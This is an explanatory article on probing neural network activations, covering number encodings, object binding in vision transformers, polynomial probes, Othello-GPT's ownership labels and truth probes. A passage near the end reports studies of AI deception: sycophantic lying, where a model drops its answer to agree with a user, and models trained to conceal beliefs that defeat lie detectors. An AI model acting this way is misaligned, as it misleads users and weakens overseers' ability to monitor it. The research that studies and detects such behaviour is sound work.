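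In the last two, the matrix W_in compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, and W_out turns the candidate's code into another 100. The probe picks the candidate for which the two lists have the largest dot product. Training adjusts both matrices, but the codes stay fixed. Every integer has a code, so the probe can score 573 without any training example of it.

Kadlčík and colleagues split the numbers into 20 folds, which puts 50 numbers in each test set. The binary and sinusoidal probes had to choose among all 1,000 candidates, so a random guess would be right once in a thousand. In two controls, the researchers replaced the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors or shuffled the real embeddings among the numbers, and accuracy was zero in both.

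On the real embeddings, the sinusoidal probe consistently did best and was close to perfect in nearly every model. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it got only four of the thousand numbers wrong: 0, 4, 977 and 999.

Kadlčík and colleagues present this as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly, but the disagreement is partly about what "linearly" means. The sinusoidal probe is a linear probe, since each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's components. The sines and cosines only constrain how the weights for one candidate relate to the weights for the next. The improvement came from dropping the assumption that larger numbers lie further along a single direction. Zhu and colleagues' MLP still predicted the logarithm of the number, and adding hidden units didn't help.

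The two studies also examined different things. Zhu and colleagues probed numbers of up to ten digits in older models, and nobody has shown that those activations encode the numbers exactly. The later result undermines only the inference that a model encodes numbers imprecisely because a probe reads them imprecisely.

Kadlčík and colleagues used the four misread numbers to check whether the wave pattern matters to the model's arithmetic. They froze the probe and adjusted the four embeddings until it read them correctly. On problems involving those numbers, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. They call the experiment anecdotal in scale. Their count of the model's ordinary mistakes also suggests that the pattern matters. The addition test used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could occur in it. It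 would appear in 0.4% of random pairs, but misread numbers appeared in 4.6% of the pairs that the model added wrongly.

OLMo 2 32B is the exception. The sinusoidal probe does poorly on its embeddings, which show little of the wave pattern, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. It must get each operand's value from the embedding, because nothing else in the prompt supplies it, so the embedding encodes the value in a form that nobody has identified. A researcher who had tested only this model with the best available probe could easily have concluded that its embeddings were imprecise.

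### Following numbers through the layers

Embeddings are only a model's starting point. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the work to every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. They also designed a stricter probe, in which each compressed feature zₖ corresponds to a single wave:

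score for n = sum over k of zₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖn)

Training sets the amplitude aₖ, phase φₖ and frequency fₖ of each wave. On numbers that did not occur in training, both sinusoidal probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most settings. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers, where the models spread numeric information over many features also used for ordinary language. The study left out models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, so the puzzle about that model remains unsolved.

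One of its experiments overturns a negative result by using a different probe. Models split large numbers into several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tested how much the last token's vector retains about the earlier pieces. Tuned Lens, a general-purpose tool that translates a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions, recovered pieces from at most two tokens back, and only about half the time. A sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding piece with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back, so the vector may not retain the most distant pieces.

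The researchers also found a flaw in their own probe. They trained it on eleven months of the year, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for every month. In all six models, the probe placed every month correctly except January. When they reversed the list so that December came first, it missed December instead. Because the error moved with the labelling, it comes from the probe rather than the models. The researchers suspect that the probe's formula cannot handle the value zero. Reversing the labels takes almost no work and would be a useful check for any probe with an ordered target.

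### Relations between two vectors

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. Several cognitive scientists doubted that such networks could bind objects, meaning group the patches that belong to the same object. They argued that the networks have no mechanism for flexible grouping and lack the feedback loops that refine object representations over time. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* by using probes to predict from the vectors x and y of two patches whether both came from the same object.

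The linear probe scores the pair as w·x + w·y + b. It cannot represent this relation, for much the same reason that no line separates the four points in the product example. If each object has one typical vector, a mixed pair always scores the average of the two same-object pairs, so its score cannot be lower than both of theirs.

The quadratic probe scores the pair as xᵀWy + b, which multiplies every number in x by every number in y and gives each product a weight. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) points out that a score of the same form determines how much one patch draws on another in an attention head, except that the matrix is learned during the network's own training, without object labels.

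In DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, the quadratic probe predicted whether two patches came from the same object with 90.2% accuracy. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The linear probe, simpler measures of similarity between the two vectors, and the next layer's attention scores all did significantly worse than the quadratic probe. The quadratic probe reached 84.2% on a transformer trained to classify images and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it reached only 76.3% at the best layer.

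An accuracy of 90% suggests that the network represents whole objects, but random pairs from the same object tend to be close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a study from October, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance d between two patches of one object. The probability of the answer "same" followed

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On one image collection, the probe's score fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with a length scale λ of about 5.5 patches. The score declined with linear, quadratic and MLP probes, but by different amounts. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest.

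The floor c seems to reflect an object's class more than its identity. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than two objects of different classes. A simple similarity measure showed a gap only about half as large. The quadratic probe therefore reads a local grouping signal plus some information about class, which is much less specific than a label for each object.

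Singal also tested MAE and found the signal near chance. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for CLIP and 0.5 for chance. AUROC here is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. This negative result comes from one probe on one layer. Li and colleagues searched every layer of MAE and found a signal slightly above their baseline, peaking early in the network. Together the two studies make it likely that MAE binds patches weakly, but neither rules out that MAE encodes binding in a form these probes miss.

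### Why polynomials are the natural next step

Researchers have tried many nonlinear probes, mostly without a principle for choosing among them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (May 2026) derives such a principle from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. If two networks with linear output layers give identical scores on every input, then, under mild conditions, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one network's final-layer vectors into the other's. A probe family should not detect a property in one network and miss it in the other just because their coordinates differ.

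The paper therefore requires the family of probes to be stable and simple. Stable means that if the family contains a probe f(x), it also contains f(Ax + b) for every invertible matrix A and shift b. Simple means that every probe's score is a weighted sum of the same finite set of basic functions. The paper proves that, apart from the trivial family that always outputs zero, every family meeting both requirements consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes and degree 2 gives quadratic ones.

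An example in one dimension shows why. Stretching and shifting x² gives (ax + b)² = a²x² + 2abx + b², which needs only x², x and a constant. Stretching sin x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list is enough. (The number probes escape this because they apply sines to the candidate numbers and leave the activations alone.)

The theorem does not rule out MLP probes, which can absorb a change of coordinates into their first layer and fail only the simplicity condition. In practice, though, their training can be fragile. The paper reports retraining probes on the same features from Pythia, a family of small open language models, after each of 20 random affine changes to them. An MLP averaged 0.848 AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.188, while a small quadratic probe averaged 0.985 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The exact symmetry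 holds only at the final layer, and the paper leaves the earlier layers as an open question.

Its main language experiment is about subject-verb agreement in number. Agreement depends on a product of the two words' features, since they agree only when both are singular or both are plural. The researchers first trained 30 linear probes for simple grammatical features and applied them to both words, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained a second probe on those scores. The most successful version was a "rank-1" quadratic, which multiplies one weighted sum of the scores by another and adds a linear term.

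| AUROC on agreement | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic products on raw activations | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
| Linear, on the 60 scores | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic, on the 60 scores | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Rank-1 quadratic, on the 60 scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 quadratic beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic includes every rank-1 quadratic, so it could have done at least as well, but it fitted its training pairs almost perfectly and generalised less well. The version on raw activations did worse than the linear probe on scores. Someone who tried only that version would probably have concluded that products don't help, so a failed quadratic probe needs as much scrutiny as a failed linear one.

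### Does the probe learn the task itself?

The standard objection to using a richer probe is that it may solve the problem on its own. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) cites this objection as the reason for using linear probes in its main experiments, although nonlinear probes scored higher and led to the same conclusions.

The objection is correct for the agreement experiment. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the network never processed them together and cannot have computed whether they agree; the quadratic probe computed that. The experiment shows that grammatical number is available at each word and that a product can combine the two values, but it is not evidence that Pythia represents agreement.

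If a probe computes a property from simpler features in a network's activations, its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network had already computed the property. To support that stronger claim, a researcher has to find out how much of the computation the probe did. Random-label control tasks are not enough for this because they measure only the probe's capacity to memorise.

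The number studies controlled well for what a probe could learn on its own. Kadlčík and colleagues tested their probe on numbers that were not in its training data, and it scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings, so memorising cannot explain its success. Zhu and colleagues tested their probe for the second number at positions before that number appears, where the model has no information about it. The probe did no better there than a probe for an unrelated random number.

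Sun and colleagues tested whether their probe was doing the addition itself. It predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even though the model answered wrongly in half of the cases. At layer 5, their MLP probes read the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should therefore have found the sum at layer 5, but the sum became readable only much deeper in the network. Even so, they think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer than that the model holds a clean copy of it.

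For object binding, the same probe with the same labels did far better on DINOv2-Large than on MAE, so the probe's own power cannot account for the higher score. The probe might still be exploiting the fact that nearby or similar-looking patches usually belong together. *I Walk the Line* (2026) addresses this with images of two identical blobs, so that appearance doesn't distinguish them. The probes did better on whole blobs than on blobs whose patches had been moved around within the same area, so the probes use the continuity of the object as well as similarity and proximity. Li and colleagues also intervened on the network by shuffling the component that their probe reads among the patches of an image, and the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%.

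### An order for trying richer probes

These results suggest trying the easiest changes first and repeating the controls at each step. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* recommends a similar progression from simple features to structured products.

1. Keep the linear probe and change its target. If a regression fails, train a classifier with separate weights for each value, or predict sines and cosines at several periods. Plotting the main directions of variation in the activations, as Sun and colleagues did, can reveal a circle before any probe does.
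2. If the property is a relation, give the probe both vectors. Train linear probes for the likely ingredients, such as the number of the subject and of the verb, and then a rank-1 quadratic on their scores.
3. If the ingredients are unknown, train a low-rank quadratic probe on the activations themselves. A full quadratic on a vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients, so it needs an enormous sample or a smaller set of features.
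4. Train an MLP last, and compare it with the quadratic as well as the linear probe.

The size of the MLP's advantage over a simpler probe indicates whether to keep investigating the form of the code. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) probed a single summary vector from DINOv2-Large for the objects in an image. A deep network did only slightly better than a much smaller quadratic probe, and the paper infers that higher-order interactions add little. A large advantage would call for more of that work, but also for checking the labels, because they turned out to be the problem when MLP probes beat linear ones on Othello boards.

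If the MLP has no advantage over a linear probe, a nonlinear code becomes less likely. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared the two at 19 layers of four audio-language models, probing for qualities of speech beyond the words. The MLP's accuracy differed from the linear probe's by between −4.1 and +0.4 points, so the linear probes were probably not missing much. But Zhu and colleagues' MLP had no advantage either, so a researcher should vary the target before accepting such a result.

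## Labels that do not match the network's own categories

A probe can also fail because its labels sort the cases into different categories than the network does. The best-documented example is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. One group of researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. A second group changed only the labels and was then able to read the board from the same network almost perfectly with a linear probe.

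### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several tiles away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named a tile, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It received neither the rules nor the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with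 one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues looked for the board in the network's activations with probes that read the 512-number vector at the latest move and classified each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. They also probed a second network, trained on championship games between human players. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
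|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The MLP probe had the same capacity on the untrained network but did little better there than the linear probe. Most of its accuracy on the trained network must therefore have come from what that network had computed, rather than from the probe computing the board from the moves. Training the network lowered the linear probe's error by only about six points, however. Li and colleagues inferred that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form", and in their conclusion described it as apparently "nonlinear in an essential way".

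### What the 20.4% consists of

Splitting the linear probe's score by class changes how we interpret its result. The overall error rate of 20.4% makes the probe look partly successful, because it classified almost four tiles in five correctly.

Telling empty tiles from occupied ones is easy. Apart from the four centre tiles, which start with discs on them, a tile is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves. Suppose the linear probe does this perfectly, so that all its errors are about colour. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so 47% of tiles hold a disc. Guessing each disc's colour at random would then give an error rate of 47/2 = 23.5%. The probe's error rate is 20.4%, so it would get the colour wrong on 20.4/47 = 43% of discs and right on 57%.

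Those two shares may be swapped. The paper also gives 52.95% as the result of always guessing "empty", in a passage that otherwise reports error rates. If this figure is an error rate too, it is the share of occupied tiles. Counting discs supports this reading. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so over the first 59 moves of a full game discs cover 34 of the 64 tiles on average, or 53%. Getting every empty tile right and guessing colours at random on the rest would then give an error rate of 26.5%, almost the same as the linear probe's 26.7% on the untrained network. The trained network's 20.4% would mean 61% accuracy on colour. Whichever way round the shares are, the probe found the empty tiles but could barely tell black from white.

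### Mine, yours or empty

Looking at single neurons led to the solution. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes neurons that were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on tile D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the reverse colours when White was. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 one of the mover's own.

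Nanda then trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move, and another only on positions with White to move. Both were nearly perfect. Their directions were almost exactly opposite, and each probe also worked fairly well on the other's positions when its output was flipped.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a single probe on all positions, using Li and colleagues' original network. They labelled each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. At the best layer, accuracy was:

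- linear probe, labels black, white and empty: 75.0%;
- MLP probe, labels black, white and empty: 98.7%;
- linear probe, labels mine, yours and empty: 99.6%.

Their linear colour probe has an error rate of 25%, higher than Li and colleagues' 20.4%, and the paper does not explain the difference. If only 47% of tiles held discs, a 25% error rate would be worse than guessing each disc's colour by coin toss. This is another reason to think that 53% of tiles held discs.

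Both groups also tested whether the network uses the information their probes decode. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their MLP probe decoded a board with one tile changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

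Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with one addition per layer. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream.

| Change to one tile | No edit | Gradient descent with the MLP probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

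The linear edit matched or beat the complicated one, so the ownership directions affect which moves the network considers legal.

### Why colour had no direction of its own

Three quantities, each equal to 1 or −1, describe an occupied tile:

- c is 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white;
- t is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is;
- m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

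A disc is "mine" when its colour c matches that of the player whose turn it is, t, so ownership is m = ct. Multiplying both sides by t gives c = mt, because t² is always 1.

If the network stores m along one direction and t along another, colour is exactly the product label from the four-point example. About half of black discs are "mine" and half are "yours", so the ownership component averages out. The same happens for white discs, so the two colours have nearly equal mean vectors and a linear probe can barely separate them.

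The difficulty disappears when every position has the same player to move. If that player is Black, c = m, and if it is White, c = −m. Nanda's two separate probes therefore succeeded and pointed in opposite directions. When he pooled the positions, the direction that indicated black on one move indicated white on the next.

An MLP probe can itself compute the product. When m and t are each 1 or −1, mt = |m + t| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to calculate the absolute value. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe had learned something like this, combining "this disc is mine" with "I am playing white". The probe's low error rate showed that the network encoded the board state, but the probe may well have computed colour from ownership itself.

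The same algebra suggests why Li and colleagues' edits worked even though they targeted colour. In any one position, changing a tile's colour c requires changing either its ownership m or t. Changing t would alter the reported colour of every other disc on the board, and their procedure penalised such side effects. Gradient descent therefore probably moved the activations along the ownership direction.

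The mutual information is about the same for both sets of labels, because the list of moves determines whose turn it is, and anyone who knows that can convert ownership into colour and back. But relabelling raised the information that a linear probe could use from a small fraction of a bit per disc to almost the maximum.

Ownership is also the more useful category for the network's task. The network predicts moves for both players, and Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour, so the same rules, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", cover both players. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attended only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network represents the board this way.

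### Was the original claim wrong?

Li and colleagues' result was right about the labels it used. Later work found no good linear probe for black and white, and Nanda and colleagues wrote that their own results "do not contradict" the earlier paper. Stated carefully, the finding is that tile colour is not linearly decodable from Othello-GPT at any layer, which is still true.

But the conclusion was about the network's representation, and it went too far. "Nonlinear in an essential way" suggests that no relabelling would make the code linear, but one did. Readers at the time took this as a claim about the network. Nanda recalls seeing the result as moderate evidence against the idea that networks store features as directions. He also reports a discussion between Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers. Olah predicted that the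 probe was computing colour from a simpler linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was really nonlinear.

Nanda and colleagues draw a broader lesson about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. On this view, a claim that a code is linear or nonlinear is incomplete without specifying the labels.

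### Tests on other networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a new eight-layer network on Othello and found the same pattern. Linear probes scored at most 75.8% with colour labels and 99.5% with ownership labels. The result is therefore not specific to one set of trained weights.

They also found that relabelling can produce an accurate probe for information the network does not use. In a single-layer network, a linear probe for ownership still reached about 90% accuracy, but editing the activations along the probe's directions had little effect on the predicted moves. The probe may have mostly detected who placed each disc, which is a good predictor of who owns it now and does not require tracking flips.

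Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They then learned linear maps from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. After mapping, the cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs they tested. They regard this as stronger evidence than earlier probing results that language models learn the layout of the board.

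Similarity between two models' vectors is weak evidence about labels, because the vectors can be similar whichever categories the models share. Yuan and Søgaard did not compare colour with ownership. The models in their similarity test were also trained on only 20,000 games each and still produced an illegal move roughly 15% to 38% of the time. The replication by Hazineh and colleagues is more informative about why the colour probe failed.

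Some probe errors remain unexplained even with the right labels. Nanda and colleagues' probe became less accurate towards the end of games. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board. The researchers could not tell whether the network stops tracking the full board once simpler rules are enough, or uses simpler rules because it tracks the board poorly.

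### Truth probes and negation

Labels can also match the network's categories in the training data but not in other data, as happened with probes for whether a statement is true.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a type of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had proposed. Each probe was an MLP with three hidden layers that took LLaMA 30B's activation vector at the end of a statement as input. They trained the probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on a subject left out of training. When that subject was scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on which LLaMA layer the vector came from.

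Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on the negated facts, and was between 43% and 56% on negated statements about companies. About half the statements in each set were true, so five of the six results were below chance. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that goes along with truth in simple sentences, rather than a representation of truth itself.

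A probe that finds nothing relevant scores about 50%, so scores well below that, such as 37%, suggest that the probes are using a feature related to the answer but with the wrong sign. A more expressive probe would not have helped, because these were already MLPs. They were trained only on affirmative statements, which cannot distinguish truth from a feature that reverses under negation.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. One, the general direction g, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other, f, flips: it points towards true statements among affirmative ones and towards false statements among negated ones. The gap between the mean vectors of true and false statements is then

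- g + f for affirmative statements;
- g − f for negated statements.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements tends to learn the direction g + f. Applied to negated statements, it separates true from false by

(g + f) · (g − f) = |g|² − |f|²

If g is longer than f, the probe still works, though less well. If they have the same length, the probe performs at chance. If f is longer, the probe's answers are reversed.

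*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured this in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact as a true and a false statement, each in affirmative and negated form. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. If the two directions are equally long, f is about 1.6 times the length of g. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it ranked true and false statements almost completely in reverse. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

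The sign along f can be interpreted as the truth value a sentence would have without its "not". It is the same for "Berlin is the capital of Germany", which is true, and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", which is false, because the city and country match in both. Ownership in Othello is similarly a disc's colour with the turn factored out. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right that their probes had picked up something other than truth. The later work shows that truth also has a direction, whereas colour in Othello has no useful one.

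The practical remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier that estimates the general truth direction and the effect of negation separately reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. It reached 95% (±2 points) on lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% (±8 points) for ordinary logistic regression.

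Adding a few negated examples may not be enough. In a second experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann included negated statements about companies in the training data and tested on negated facts, and also did the reverse. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. But the training set for the first of these tests had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe could do very well in training while still relying on the direction that flips under negation.

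### How general are truth directions?

Negation reverses a truth probe, and other contexts may too. In a discussion of the summary, a reader asked whether the supposedly general direction might also flip on French text or in another untested setting. The respondent conceded that the direction could be a combination of several features, since no one can test every change of data.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested several such changes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained linear probes on five kinds of truth: by definition, about the world, by logic, within fiction, and about ethical conduct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, in two other settings:

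- In *sycophantic lying*, the model drops its original answer to agree with the user.
- In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The second setting reverses the labels on purpose. A probe that read only factual truth should score near 0 there, and one that read only whether the model was meeting expectations should score near 1, so a score near chance fits neither. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so its answers were partly reversed.

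A single linear probe trained on all the settings together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because the training data may not have been varied enough to find it. They propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

The joint probe is weaker evidence for a general notion of truth than it may appear. If each setting had its own direction and these directions interfered little, a probe could add them together and succeed in every setting it was trained on. Testing it on a kind of lie left out of training would separate the two explanations. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing activations along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing along the directions for particular domains improved them. A probe can read the general direction, but there is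 little evidence so far that the model uses it.

Training models to behave as chatbots seems to widen the gap. In the 70B model, probes for four of the ordinary kinds of truth fell from 0.74 to 0.62 on sycophantic lying after that training. Vicidomini found that mixing kinds of fact also lowers scores, mainly when the probe uses a single direction. When 250 pairs of statements came from two quite different datasets instead of one, the score for a single direction fell from 0.792 to 0.638, while a full linear probe fell only from 0.854 to 0.841.

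Several failures remain that balancing affirmative and negated statements does not fix:

- *Long conversations.* *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short conversations do very poorly on longer ones if the lie comes before the end. A fixed closing phrase that asks the model to think about truth and lies improves the result considerably, so part of the trouble may be which token the probe reads.
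- *Trained-in deception.* AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests on 13 models deliberately trained to conceal beliefs, where the researchers had verified the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that worked better on more capable models when a prompt told them to lie became much less accurate on these 13.
- *Scripted lies.* Anthropic raises the possibility that detectors trained on lies the model did not produce itself learn the wrong features.

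Deception adds a labelling problem that Othello does not have. Researchers always know whose disc is on an Othello tile, but to label a statement as a lie, they have to know what the model believes. The AISI work notes that many earlier test models had no verified beliefs. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the probe may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

### Finding better labels

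The Othello and truth cases suggest a way to check, with existing kinds of probes, whether a failure is due to the labels.

A researcher can start by listing context variables, meaning anything the network can detect that might change how it stores the property. Examples include whose turn it is, whether a sentence is negated, the language of the text, the speaker, the instructions in the prompt and whether a token's position is odd or even. The network's task is a good guide because the network is most likely to store the distinctions it needs for its output. Three results should prompt a search for such variables: an MLP probe that does far better than a linear one, a probe that scores well below chance on new data, and neurons that change their response with context, like the ones Nanda noticed.

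If researchers have no candidate for the network's own category, matched pairs can reveal one. Vicidomini computed the difference between the vectors for paired statements that differed only in whether they were true, mixing affirmative and negated pairs. The main direction of variation in these differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the direction that flips under negation, even though the method used no information about which pairs were negated.

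The next step is to split the data by one variable and train a separate linear probe on each stratum. Each stratum needs its own baseline because class balance may differ between strata. A fair comparison also requires a pooled probe trained on the same number of examples as each separate probe.

Then compare the probes. The most direct test is to apply each one to the other strata, both as it is and with its output flipped. Comparing the weights by their plain cosine can mislead, because in a vector of thousands of numbers most directions hardly vary and the weights along them are largely noise. Ying and colleagues used a version of the cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

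similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test vectors. This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

| Probes trained within strata | Likely explanation | What to do next |
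|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with opposite directions | The network stores the property multiplied by the context variable | Flip the labels in one stratum and train one probe on all the data |
| Accurate, with unrelated or partly opposed directions | The network uses different codes in different contexts, perhaps alongside a shared one | Train on equal amounts from every stratum and test on a context left out |
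| Accurate, with the same direction | The context shifts the vectors but leaves the code alone | Give each stratum its own threshold |
| No better than the baseline | This variable is not the cause | Try another variable, a richer probe or another layer |

Relabelling succeeds if a single probe trained with the new labels does about as well on fresh data as the separate probes did. In Othello, a single probe reached 99.6% accuracy over all positions. For truth probes, flipping the labels would produce a probe that accurately detects whether a sentence would be true without its "not", which is the wrong property. A researcher who wants to detect falsehoods should train on balanced data instead.

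### Costs and traps

Splitting 10,000 examples by six yes-or-no variables gives 64 strata of about 156 examples each. That is too few for a linear probe on a 512-dimensional vector, which may score poorly on new examples even if the vector encodes the property. It is safer to test one variable at a time and combine only those that make a difference.

Searching through labels can also produce false discoveries. With 64 strata, there are 2⁶³ different ways to flip the labels in some strata and not others. Some will look good by luck, so the final test needs fresh data, as it does after a search over layers. Randomly splitting the examples into groups of the same sizes provides a control, because a random split should bring no improvement.

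Stratifying the data by a variable that depends on the model's output can reveal the label to the probe. Suppose a researcher asks a model yes-or-no questions and looks only at the ones it got wrong. The correct answer is then always the opposite of the model's answer, so a probe that detects only what the model is about to say will predict the correct answer perfectly and appear to have found hidden knowledge of the truth. Variables fixed by the input, such as whose turn it is, do not cause this error.

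New labels may also be easier for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, so they need their own untrained-network baseline. The Othello work has a weak one. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, which is less than a probe would get by always answering "empty". That probe cannot have been well fitted, so it is little help in estimating how much of the ownership score a random network could support. Their case is convincing because of the evidence from editing the activations.

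The negative result for the old labels still holds after a better set is found. If Othello-GPT stores ownership and turn separately, it may never combine them into black and white, and the linear probe's negative result still applies to the question of whether it represents colour as such. The two probe results are most useful when reported together, with the context variable that connects them.

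## The wrong layer, position or summary of the activations

A probe of the right form, trained on well-chosen labels, still fails if it reads the wrong part of the network. The researcher may choose a layer that is too early or too late, choose the wrong token, or lose the signal by averaging the activations. In all three cases the property may be easy to read somewhere else, and a more powerful probe in the same place may not help.

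### How information reaches a vector

MLP blocks and attention heads write to a transformer's residual stream. An MLP block works on one token's vector at a time, and only attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of what it reads from them to the current token's vector.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) uses the example of a model that answers a question with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Before the first layer, the vector at "Connecticut" identifies little more than the word. Over the next layers, attention can bring in "capital" from earlier in the sentence, and the MLP blocks can add facts about the combination. By the last layer at "is", the vector has to favour "Hartford", because the model predicts the next word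 from it. At "city", the model uses the vector to predict whatever follows "city", and the vector will hold "Hartford" in a readable form only if an attention head has copied the name forward.

A 200-token conversation in a 32-layer model produces 6,400 residual-stream vectors, and a typical probe reads one of them. The right layer depends on the property. In the model that Sun and colleagues studied, the sum of two numbers became readable only well after the numbers themselves, so a probe for the sum at an early layer would have failed. Layers add to the residual stream, so an early signal can survive to the end, but other components can also swamp or cancel it. The faint object-binding signal in the image model MAE peaked early, so a probe on a late layer could easily have missed it.

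### Reading the answer instead of the full stop

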